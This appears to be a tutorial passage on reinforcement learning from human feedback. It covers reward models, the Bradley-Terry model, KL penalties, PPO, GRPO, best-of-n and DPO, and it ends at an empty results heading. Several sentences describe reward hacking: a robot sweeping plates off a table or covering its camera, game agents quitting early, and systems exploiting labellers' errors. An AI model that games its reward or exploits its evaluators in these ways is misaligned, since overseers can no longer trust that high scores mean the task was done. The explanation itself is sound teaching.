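# Training machines on human feedback in robotics, translation, summarisation, question answering and instruction following

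## How a system can learn its goal from human judgments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine to do a task when people can tell a good result from a bad one but cannot write down the rule they use. People judge samples of the machine's output. Usually a second model then learns to predict those judgments as a score, and the machine learns to produce output that scores higher. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots, video games and translation before it became a common part of training language models. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys its spread to speech and images.

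Human feedback is any judgment a person makes about what a system did, such as a star rating, a choice between two outputs, a correction or a click. A person who gives such feedback for training is a labeller, whether they are a hired worker, a volunteer or an ordinary user of a product.

### Specifying, demonstrating and judging

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step the system observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number for how good the step was. The system chooses actions using a rule called its policy, which often includes some randomness. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the average total reward over a run. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the reward usually comes once, for the finished text.

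None of this settles where the reward comes from. A video game supplies a score. Most useful tasks do not.

A reward for a robot that clears tables is hard to specify because it has to be a function of what the robot's sensors register. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar case to show this difficulty. If a designer gives a point for every object that leaves the camera's view of the tabletop, the robot can earn full marks by sweeping the plates onto the floor or throwing a cloth over the camera. The designer can subtract points for breakage, but then has to define both "broken" and "put away" in terms of pixels and forces.

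Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high reward through a loophole without doing the task. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention game-playing systems that quit early to avoid negative rewards. They also identify a less obvious cause, the rewards for partial progress that designers add because success is often too rare a signal to learn from. Each added reward risks rewarding something that merely tends to accompany success.

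Text has the same problem. ROUGE, a common quality metric for summaries, counts how many word sequences from a human-written reference summary also appear in the machine's summary, so it gives little credit to a good summary in different words. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) set out to replace it as a training reward in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023) note more generally in *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback for text generation, that such metrics miss paraphrase and variation in style.

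If the goal is hard to write down, a person can instead show the machine what to do. The system can imitate the demonstrations directly, or it can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward that the demonstrator seems to be pursuing. Both methods need a person who can perform the task in a form the machine can use. Almost anyone can clear a table by hand, but far fewer people can do it by steering a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own, and for some robots nobody can. Kaufmann and colleagues add that several different rewards can explain the same demonstrations, that imitators struggle to do better than the person they imitate, and that people do not always demonstrate what they want a machine to do.

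Demonstrations of writing are much easier to get, but imitating them has a different weakness. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that training a model to reproduce human-written text does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a harmless synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce poor examples along with good ones.

Someone who could not program or steer a robot can still look at the table afterwards and see whether it spilled anything. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base their case for learned rewards on the assumptions that a machine can learn what users intend accurately enough from data, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. The labeller does not have to know which arm movement caused a spill, because the learning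 algorithm works that out, along with how to achieve what people want.

The second assumption does not hold for every task. Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception, since checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as finding the answer. They argue that the assumption holds again if the user also wants an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to produce. That is plausible, but a fluent explanation can also mislead, and Kaufmann and colleagues report the worry that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgment. Anyone applying the method has to ask whether the available labellers can tell good output from bad in the time they have.

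Researchers can sometimes change the task to make judging easier. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to answer questions using a text-based web browser, and required it to collect passages from the pages it visited. Labellers could then check claims against the quoted passages without doing their own research. The project also shows why demonstrations are still useful. A language model does not know the format of the browser's commands, so the researchers first trained it on examples of people using the browser before using judgments of its answers.

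### What a judgment tells the system

The two most common forms of feedback are comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two outputs, and ratings, in which a person scores a single output. Neither provides a correct answer, unlike ordinary supervised training, where a translation system, for example, learns from sentences paired with human translations.

Feedback on a single output gives a system especially little information. If a shopper gives a translated product title two stars, the system can learn that the title was poor, but not which word was wrong or what a better title would be. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a gambler who pulls one lever learns what that machine pays but nothing about the others. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler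 and Urvoy, 2016) defines it as feedback from which the learner can't tell what the correct output looks like or what would have happened if it had produced a different one.

Limited feedback is still worth having because, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), it is unrealistic to expect anything more from people using a chatbot, a summarisation tool or a commercial translation system. However, the system has to try different outputs to find out which are better. Some will be worse than what it already had, and a company may not want its customers to see them. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) therefore used a log of feedback that eBay users had given to an older translation system.

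### Spreading a few judgments over many attempts

Having a person watch every attempt and supply the reward directly is possible in principle but impractical, because training takes so many attempts. Christiano and colleagues say such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), each policy produced two million outputs during training. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to compare two short video clips. At four seconds each, judging two million outputs would take more than 2,200 hours of uninterrupted work for a single training run, and reading a summary takes longer than watching a clip.

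The solution is to train a model to stand in for the labellers. This reward model takes an output and the prompt or situation that led to it, and returns a score. It learns from the judged examples by supervised learning, as an image classifier learns to tell cats from dogs, and can then score outputs that no person has seen. Suppose labellers have compared a few hundred clips of the table-clearing robot and mostly preferred those in which plates end up in the rack. If the reward model has learned the right pattern, it will score a new clip with a plate in the rack above one with a plate on the floor. Ziegler and colleagues used about 5,000 human judgments for their simplest tasks and 60,000 for summarisation, while the reward model scored two million outputs.

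The gap is even wider in translation. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, collected judgments of 800 translations, while standard training of a translation system uses millions of sentences. They used a reward model because it can generalise from a small number of judgments and then supply as much feedback as training requires. *APRIL* (2018), an interactive summarisation system, also fits a model to all the preferences it collects, so that every judgment continues to affect the scores. An earlier method used each preference for one update of the policy and then discarded it.

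A reward model can also score data recorded before the model existed. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) kept the recordings their robots had produced while working on many different tasks. For each new task, they learned a reward from human judgments and used it to score the entire archive, so that recordings made for other tasks became training data for the new one.

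Keeping the reward model separate from the policy helps developers distinguish between two faults that need different fixes. When a system misbehaves, they can check whether the reward model gives high scores to bad output, in which case the goal is wrong, or whether the scores are sound and the policy has not yet learned to produce output that scores well.

The scores are still estimates, however, and are most reliable for outputs similar to those that labellers judged. Training the policy tends to produce different outputs, which is the main reason the procedure often has to be repeated.

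### The procedure in four steps

Projects divide the work differently, and some published accounts list three steps where others list four. The substance is as follows.

1. The current policy produces outputs. A simulated robot moves about and the researchers cut clips from the recording, or a summariser writes several summaries of the same post.
2. Labellers judge a sample of the outputs. Most often they see two for the same task and pick the better one. Christiano and colleagues also let them call a pair equally good, or impossible to compare, and left the incomparable pairs out of the data.
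3. The researchers fit the reward model to the judgments, so that it tends to give the higher score to the output that people preferred.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to increase the reward model's score. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models, researchers commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a fixed earlier version of itself, the reference policy.

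The system's starting point depends on the application. The simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues began with random policies, so the first clips showed no skill. A language model has already learned from a large body of text, and often from demonstrations too. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers write example answers to prompts and trained the model on them before collecting any comparisons.

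Step 4 is a loop that can run millions of times without a person taking part. A larger loop leads from step 4 back to step 1. The improved policy produces new outputs, labellers judge them, the researchers refit the reward model to the old and new judgments together, and policy training resumes. This way, the reward model's training data includes the kind of output that the policy now produces.

Systems vary in how often they repeat the larger loop. Christiano and colleagues ran all the steps at the same time, collecting judgments while the robot was still learning. In their experiments with continuing data collection, Ziegler and colleagues fitted the reward model once before policy training and 19 more times during it. Stiennon and colleagues sent labellers large batches and retrained between them. Ouyang and colleagues note that the loop can continue indefinitely, but most of their comparisons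 were of outputs from models that had not yet gone through step 4. The eBay project could not return to step 1 because its feedback came from a log. Böhm and colleagues likewise relied on ratings that crowd workers had given for an earlier dataset. When assessing such a system, it is important to know which policy produced the outputs that labellers saw, because a reward model fitted only to early outputs may be a poor guide to later ones.

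Some projects also skip a step. The eBay researchers tried using star ratings directly as the reward, without a reward model. Nakano and colleagues tried replacing step 4 with best-of-n, in which the system draws several answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without training the policy further.

### From robots and translation to general-purpose language models

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the method to experiments in which people rewarded a learning system by hand. TAMER, from 2009, treated a person's feedback as a direct estimate of how good an action was in the long run. In 2011 two groups independently proposed learning from preferences between behaviours instead of numerical rewards. Christiano and colleagues later described the basic approach of *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), which is unrelated to the summarisation system of the same name, as the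 same as their own. But *APRIL* used small tasks and preferences between whole runs, while their 2017 work brought in short clips and deep neural networks.

Translation researchers came to the idea through the bandit problems of online advertising, where the only feedback is whether a user clicks on the advert shown. At first, Sokolov and colleagues used a program instead of human judges to score each translation against a reference hidden from the learner. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, made the simulated scores coarser and noisier to resemble the quick ratings people give. Translation researchers began using judgments from real people in 2018, four years before Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to a language model meant to follow instructions of almost any kind.

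| Year | Application | What was judged | Who judged | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Translation | Single translations | A program simulating a user | Sokolov and colleagues |
| 2017 | Simulated robots and video games | Pairs of clips, one to two seconds long | Contractors, sometimes the researchers | Christiano and colleagues |
| 2018 | Translation | Product titles, through star ratings and through searches and clicks | eBay users | Kreutzer and colleagues |
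| 2018 | Translation | Sentences from talks, rated singly or compared in pairs | University students | Kreutzer and colleagues |
| 2019 | Physical robots | Recorded robot behaviour | Human annotators | Cabi and colleagues |
| 2019 | Summarisation | Single summaries of news articles | Crowd workers | Böhm and colleagues |
| 2019 | Summarisation and continuing a text in a given style | Sets of four outputs, from which to pick the best | Labellers hired through the company Scale AI | Ziegler and colleagues |
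| 2020 | Summarisation | Pairs of summaries of Reddit posts | Hired labellers | Stiennon and colleagues |
| 2021 | Question answering | Pairs of answers with quoted sources | Contractors | Nakano and colleagues |
| 2022 | Instruction following | Several outputs for one prompt, ranked | About 40 contractors | Ouyang and colleagues |

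## Fitting a reward model and optimising against it

Most projects turn comparisons into rewards by assuming a simple model of how people choose, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every output has a hidden score, which here is its reward. People usually choose the output with the higher reward, and do so more reliably when the gap is larger. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

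P(A preferred) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With rewards of 2 and 1, the model predicts that labellers will prefer the first output 73.1% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts how likely one player is to beat the other. For a clip of a robot, the reward model scores every step, and the sum over the clip goes into the formula.

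To fit the reward model, researchers minimise a cross-entropy loss. For each comparison, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice (all logarithms here are natural ones):

loss = −log P(the output that the labeller chose)

In the example, the loss is 0.313 if the labeller prefers the first output, as the model predicts, and 1.313 if the labeller prefers the second. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average loss. If many people judged this pair and 73.1% of them chose the first output, a gap of exactly 1 would give the lowest average. Christiano and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each clip, which moves the two rewards closer together.

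The size of the gap therefore comes from how often people disagree. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that, as a result, a labeller who sometimes errs can be more informative than one who never does. Perfectly consistent answers show the order of two outputs but not the distance between them.

Labellers sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts that errors almost vanish as the gap in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random. For rewards of 2 and 1, this lowers the predicted chance that the labeller picks the better output from 73.1% to 0.9 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 70.8%. The effect is much larger when the rewards are far apart. With rewards of 10 and 0, one wrong key press produces a loss of about 10 under the plain model, which is enough to distort a reward model that was right. Under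 the 10% assumption, the prediction can't go above 95%, so the loss from a single answer stays below 3.

The formula also gives the same result for a divided group of labellers as for one undecided person. Suppose 70% of labellers always prefer blunt answers and 30% always prefer gentle ones. The best-fitting gap is 0.85 in favour of bluntness, the same as if every labeller mildly preferred it. A policy trained on that reward will tend to be blunt with everybody. Kaufmann and colleagues describe work that fits a separate reward for each labeller or group, though a single reward for all labellers is more common.

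Researchers favour this curve partly because it is easy to compute with, and its shape is not a discovery about human judgment. Any rising curve that treats the two outputs symmetrically would do. For robots, Kaufmann and colleagues' survey also describes a more substantial alternative, which assumes that people judge a clip by how far the behaviour fell short of the best available, rather than by the total reward it collected.

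### What comparisons leave open

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73.1% preference probability as rewards of 2 and 1, so comparison data cannot determine the overall level of the rewards.

For language models, the comparisons leave more about the reward undetermined, because labellers nearly always compare two answers to the same prompt. The reward model can then add a different constant for every prompt without changing any prediction. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only in this way. A summary that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a summary of a different post that scores 1, so a developer who discards every answer below a fixed score is assuming that scores are comparable across prompts, which the comparisons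 don't establish. This is less of a problem for robot clips, because the clips in a pair generally start from different situations, so the comparisons connect one situation with another.

Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the reward, so researchers normalise it. Christiano and colleagues give the rewards a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. Rafailov and colleagues report that earlier language projects also set the mean to zero, to reduce the reward's variance.

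The overall level of the reward can still matter for a robot. When runs differ in length, adding a constant to the reward at every step favours longer runs, or shorter ones if the constant is negative. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot show which constant is right.

The scale of the rewards depends on how consistent people are assumed to be. Some versions of the model multiply the reward gap by a rationality coefficient, which is high for a careful labeller and low for an erratic one. With a coefficient of 2, a gap of 0.5 predicts the same 73.1% as a gap of 1 with a coefficient of 1. A labeller's answers alone therefore cannot show whether they are careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, estimating the coefficient requires calibration questions with known rewards, which most tasks lack.

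For text, the reward model is often a copy of the language model that was trained on demonstrations, with an added final layer that outputs one number. It therefore starts with a good deal of knowledge about language, but a large network can still memorise a small set of judgments. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their normalised scores. They held back some comparisons for each model and adjusted a penalty on large weights until the loss on those comparisons was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

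### From ratings to scores

Ratings need no model of choice. The reward model predicts the rating itself, and researchers minimise the average squared error:

loss = average of (rating − predicted reward)²

If a translation has a rating of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the model predicts 0.6, the squared error is 0.04. Unlike comparisons, ratings fix the absolute level of the scores and let scores for different source sentences share one scale.

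People use a rating scale differently. A 4 is high praise from someone who averages 2.5 but means little from someone who gives nearly everything a 4. In their translation study, Kreutzer and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting each person's average from their ratings and dividing by their standard deviation. They then averaged the adjusted ratings of each translation across people and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. No similar correction exists for comparisons. Reward models fitted to ratings were also more accurate in that study than those fitted to comparisons, although comparisons have been the usual choice for language models.

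### Rewarding a policy without letting it drift

For language models, the standard objective is the average reward minus the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, which is usually the model as it was after training on demonstrations:

objective = average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the reference policy and β sets the price of drift. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a single prompt is

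KL(π‖π₀) = sum over outputs y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The penalty is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy concentrates on outputs the reference policy rarely produced. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: to keep the policy to outputs where the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from settling on a single high-scoring answer. A third reason is that a policy close to the reference policy should keep most of the reference policy's abilities.

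This objective has an exact solution, which takes three steps to derive.

1. Put both terms under one sum. The objective is the sum over outputs of π(y) × (r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))).
2. Define a new policy q(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(q(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z.
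3. Substitute this for r(y) in the first step. The terms in π₀ cancel, and the objective becomes β log Z − β × KL(π‖q).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is at most zero, and is zero only when π equals q. So q is the best policy, and we get it by multiplying each output's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and renormalising.

Take a prompt with three possible outputs:

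| Output | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward), for β = 1 | New probability at β = 1 | New probability at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.0001 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Third | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

At β = 1, the average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35 and the KL divergence is 0.32, so the objective is 1.03. Always choosing the third output would give a reward of 2, but the divergence would be 1.61 and the objective only 0.39. At β = 0.2, the penalty on divergence is so small that nearly all the probability goes to the third output.

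The solution multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, so an output that the reference policy would never produce still has probability zero. Training of this kind can make a rare good answer common, but it cannot introduce new ones. If the reward model overrates a bad output by one point, the odds of that output against the alternatives are too high by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.2. Low values of β therefore increase the risk of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after people have stopped finding the outputs better.

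Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β copied from another project is of little use unless the rewards have a similar spread.

### Policy gradients

Nobody can compute this solution directly for real text, because Z is a sum over every possible output. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of twenty pieces. The methods below approximate the solution, or a similar one, without computing the sum.

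Most of the early projects used policy gradients. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, Lambert reduces these algorithms to one rule. After each output, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters in proportion to the output's quality score, making that output more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. The rule requires only samples and their scores, so it suits text, where word choices are discrete and gradients cannot be computed through them.

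REINFORCE is the simplest version. It measures an output's quality as the reward minus a baseline, such as the running average of recent rewards that Kreutzer and colleagues used. In the example, the average reward under the reference policy is 0.7, and using that as the baseline gives the three outputs values of −0.7, +0.3 and +1.3. The baseline makes the updates much less erratic without changing their average direction. Without it, sampling the second output would always push its probability up strongly, even after the policy had learned to do better.

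Researchers apply the penalty by subtracting β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) from the reward of each sampled output. At the solution for β = 1, the third output is 2.6 times as likely as it was originally, so its reward drops from 2 to 1.03. The first output has become less likely, so its reward rises to 1.03. The second output's adjusted reward is also 1.03. Because all three are equal, shifting probability from one output to another would not increase the average adjusted reward.

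A single large update can ruin a policy, because the samples used to compute it came from the policy before the update. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits how far each update can move the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has a similar effect with less computation. It compares each action's probability before and after the update, and its objective stops improving once the ratio moves beyond a narrow range, commonly 20% either way.

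Trust-region limits are easy to confuse with the KL penalty, but they restrict only how far each update can move the policy, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty measures distance from a fixed reference policy.

Christiano and colleagues used TRPO for simulated robots and a related method, advantage actor-critic (A2C), for video games. They preferred these policy gradient methods, which learn from recent behaviour, because their reward model kept changing as new comparisons arrived. TRPO can explore too little when the reward shifts, so they had to adjust its bonus for random behaviour. Other algorithms learn from stored experience, and the recorded rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes. Kaufmann and colleagues report that these algorithms also work if researchers recompute the stored rewards after every update.

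PPO became the standard for language models, but it is demanding to run. The policy, the reward model and a frozen copy of the reference policy must all be available during training. PPO adds a fourth large language model, which estimates how well a partly written text will turn out and so provides a baseline for each word. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't need this fourth model. Instead, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and their average score serves as the baseline. If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the algorithm subtracts the average of 2 and divides by the standard deviation, which gives −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. If all the scores are identical, the policy learns nothing from that group. Lambert notes that GRPO is particularly popular for reasoning tasks and that several projects have gone back to REINFORCE-style methods to save memory.

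All these algorithms need a policy that can keep producing new outputs and a reward model that can score them. Lambert adds that the data usually matter more than the choice of algorithm.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 4 in the example, it keeps the third output if any of the four draws produces it, which has probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59. It keeps the first only if all four draws produce it, which has probability 0.06, and it keeps the second with the remaining probability of 0.35.

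This shifts the distribution of outputs much as training does, and researchers want to know by how much. Rank all possible outputs from worst to best, and let u, between 0 and 1, be an output's place in the ranking. The best of n draws falls at or below u with probability uⁿ, which makes an output at u more likely than before by a factor of n × uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the outputs that best-of-n returns gives a KL divergence of

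log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4 this is 0.64, and for n = 64 it is 3.17. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have used it as an exact value. Its derivation assumes that no two draws are alike. In the three-output example with n = 4, the true figure is 0.56. In their example of a fair coin with one preferred side, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

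The error is negligible for long texts, where any particular output is very unlikely. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by less than 0.01 at n = 64. For one-word answers, the formula can greatly overstate the drift, which would make best-of-n look worse than it is on a chart of reward against KL divergence.

Beirami and colleagues also show that, by the reward model's scores, the best of n draws beats a fresh draw from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4. People may see a smaller improvement.

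Developers can use best-of-n whenever a system can produce several complete outputs before committing to one. It involves no training and no β, and because it depends only on which output scores highest, it doesn't matter that the rewards have no fixed level or scale. In several studies that Beirami and colleagues cite, it achieved a better trade-off between win rate and drift than reinforcement learning did. However, every answer takes n times as much computation to produce for as long as the system is in use. Some developers therefore train a model to imitate the winning outputs, as Meta did for its language model Llama 2.

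Best-of-n sampling produces a distribution close to the solution of the KL-penalised objective, but not identical to it. A variant draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(reward/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the distance between this variant's distribution and the exact solution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For the three-output example at β = 1, the paper's bound on the KL divergence between them is 0.17 for n = 4 and 0.05 for n = 16.

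### Direct preference optimisation

The solution can also serve in the other direction. Instead of asking which policy is best for a known reward, Rafailov and colleagues asked for which reward a given policy would be best. Step 2 of the derivation contains the answer, with the policy π in place of q:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

Z is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences. When two answers to one prompt are compared, Z cancels. Substituting the rest into the cross-entropy loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

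loss = −log σ(β log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − β log(π(l) / π₀(l)))

Here w is the answer the labeller preferred, l is the other one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns a gap in reward into a probability. Researchers minimise this loss by adjusting the policy directly, as in ordinary supervised learning. They need no separate reward model, and the policy does not have to produce any text during training.

The two routes agree in the three-output example. At the β = 1 solution, log(π/π₀) is 0.97 for the third output and −0.03 for the second. The gap is 1, the same as the gap between their rewards, so the policy predicts a 73.1% preference for the third over the second.

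Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, giving more weight to pairs the policy currently ranks wrongly. At the start, when the policy equals the reference policy, every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair the policy ranks correctly by a gap of 1 has a weight of 0.27, and one it ranks wrongly by the same gap has a weight of 0.73. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

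In the original experiments, DPO controlled the sentiment of texts better than PPO and was as good or better at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, so these results alone don't show which method is better for much larger systems. DPO's simplicity is still an advantage for a team that has a set of comparisons and little computing power.

DPO needs comparisons between answers, a policy whose probabilities researchers can compute, and a reference policy, ideally the model that wrote those answers. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute on the preferred answers.

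Direct preference optimisation also restrains drift less directly than the original objective does. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the restraint as implicit in the use of the reference policy. If a pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, whatever the value of β, and it has no term for answers outside the data. For this reason, developers often stop training early or collect comparisons of the new policy's answers.

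### Logged outputs and target rewards

Feedback may also come from a log of an older system's outputs, as it did in the eBay project. Kreutzer and colleagues trained on such a log by maximising the average of each translation's reward times its probability under the new policy. On its own, this objective has a flaw: if all rewards are positive, the policy can raise the average by making every logged translation more likely, including the bad ones. They therefore divided each probability by the sum of the probabilities in the same small training batch, so that one translation's share can rise only if the share of others falls.

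The usual statistical correction for old data divides by the probability that the old system gave to its output. This doesn't help here, because a commercial system typically returns its single best translation every time, so the policy can learn only about the translations that the old system chose. Kreutzer and colleagues got larger gains by fitting a reward model to the log and then training on new outputs. This avoids the limit only as far as the reward model can be trusted on those outputs.

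Another option for stored data is to train the policy with the reward as part of its input. Each training example has a prompt, a score and an output that earned that score, and the policy learns by imitation to produce outputs that fit the score. After training, the developer asks for a high score. With the example's three outputs, asking for a score of 2 would yield the third. The training is as stable as other supervised learning, and poor outputs are useful because they show what a low score looks like. But if the developer asks for a score higher than any in the data, the policy has to extrapolate, and the output may be no better. The policy may also learn to copy actions that succeeded only by luck.

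### Finished texts and moving robots

Several of these methods depend on a feature of text generation that robotics lacks. When a language model adds a word to the text, the only change is the added word, and the system can return to the prompt and start again. Researchers can therefore treat the entire answer as one action with one score, which Kaufmann and colleagues describe as a bandit problem. Best-of-n and DPO both rely on this view.

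When a robot pushes a cup, it changes what its camera records next, and the result is unknown until it acts. Outside a simulator, it cannot try sixteen pushes on the same cup and keep the best. Its algorithm has to explore to learn which early movements lead to good situations later. Work on robots therefore relies on reinforcement learning algorithms designed for many steps, and collecting experience can take more effort than collecting judgments.

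A robot is in one respect easier to train than a language model, because its reward model spreads the score for a clip over the clip's steps. Movements that appear often in preferred clips therefore tend to get high rewards, and the robot receives useful signals long before it finishes the task. A language model usually gets a single number for several hundred words. Kaufmann and colleagues mention one remedy, dividing that number among the words using the reward model's attention weights.

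Of the projects in the table, only the language-model ones explicitly penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy. Christiano and colleagues had no earlier robot policy worth staying close to, so they relied on new comparisons collected during training to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changed. The translation study made its sampling less random so that the policy rarely tried translations unlike those the reward model was trained on.

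| Application | Labels | Reward model | Optimiser | Restraint on drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots and video games (Christiano and colleagues) | Comparisons of clips | Bradley-Terry, with 10% random answers; average of several models | TRPO for robots, A2C for games | New comparisons during training; no reference policy |
| Physical robots (Cabi and colleagues) | Curves that people draw over a recording to mark progress | Score for each moment of a recording, fitted to the curves | Reinforcement learning on recorded experience | New recordings and annotations between rounds |
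| Translation of talks (Kreutzer and colleagues) | Five-point ratings, or comparisons | Squared error for ratings, Bradley-Terry for comparisons | REINFORCE | Less random sampling |
| Translation of eBay product titles (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues) | Star ratings, or searches and clicks | None when learning directly from ratings | Learning from a log | Learning only from logged translations |
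| Summarisation (Stiennon and colleagues) | Comparisons | Bradley-Terry | PPO | KL penalty |
| Question answering (Nakano and colleagues) | Comparisons | Bradley-Terry | Best-of-n, PPO, or both | Size of n; KL penalty with PPO |
| Instruction following (Ouyang and colleagues) | Rankings, which the researchers split into pairs | Bradley-Terry | PPO | KL penalty |

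## Teaching simulated robots and video game players

Simulated robots and video games suit early tests of the method because they already have a score. Researchers can hide the score during training, let the policy learn from comparisons alone, and then use the score to measure how well it did. They can also replace people with a scripted labeller, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher hidden score. Most results in this field come from scripted labellers because they are free and answer instantly, but these results don't show whether people would have given similar answers.

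### Comparisons of longer runs

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, tested their method on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. A talk on the work, *Direct Policy Ranking with Robot Data Streams* (2011), describes a four-step loop. The robot demonstrates a candidate policy, an expert ranks it against others, the rankings update an estimate of how good any policy is, and the robot uses that estimate to build the next candidate. The group's follow-up, *APRIL*, gives swarm robotics as a case where an expert can hardly write a reward or demonstrate the behaviour, but can still rank what the robots do.

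The expert judged whole runs, and the reward was a weighted sum of features that the researchers had coded by hand. That works only if somebody already knows which features matter. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), used comparisons of short runs that began from the same state to fit a model of the policy the expert had in mind. They also relied on hand-coded features. According to Christiano and colleagues, a program based on Wilson's own model of the expert supplied the answers, so it is unclear whether the method can work with real people.

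### Short clips, judged while the policy learns

Christiano and colleagues used clips of about a second and a half and needed no hand-coded features. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, with less than ten times the human effort.

The first comparisons used clips from a policy with random settings. They made up a quarter of all the comparisons for a robot, and 500 of the 5,500 for a game. After that, a program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed. Each of the team's three reward models predicted which clip a person would prefer, and the program sent labellers the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Labellers compared fewer pairs per step as training went on, and after two million steps of robot training the rate was about half what it had been at the start.

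Contractors had to choose the clip "in which better things happen", judging only what they saw in it and ignoring how the player got into trouble or how many lives it had left. This rule follows from the Bradley-Terry loss, which adds up the rewards within each clip, so a contractor who marks a clip down for an earlier mistake assigns the blame to the wrong steps. For games, contractors first had to play for five minutes themselves.

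The researchers also removed hints about the goal from the tasks. They blacked out the score on the screen and let a robot's run continue after it fell over, since ending it early would have revealed that falling is bad. Such hints are worth looking for when assessing similar experiments.

### Results on robots and games

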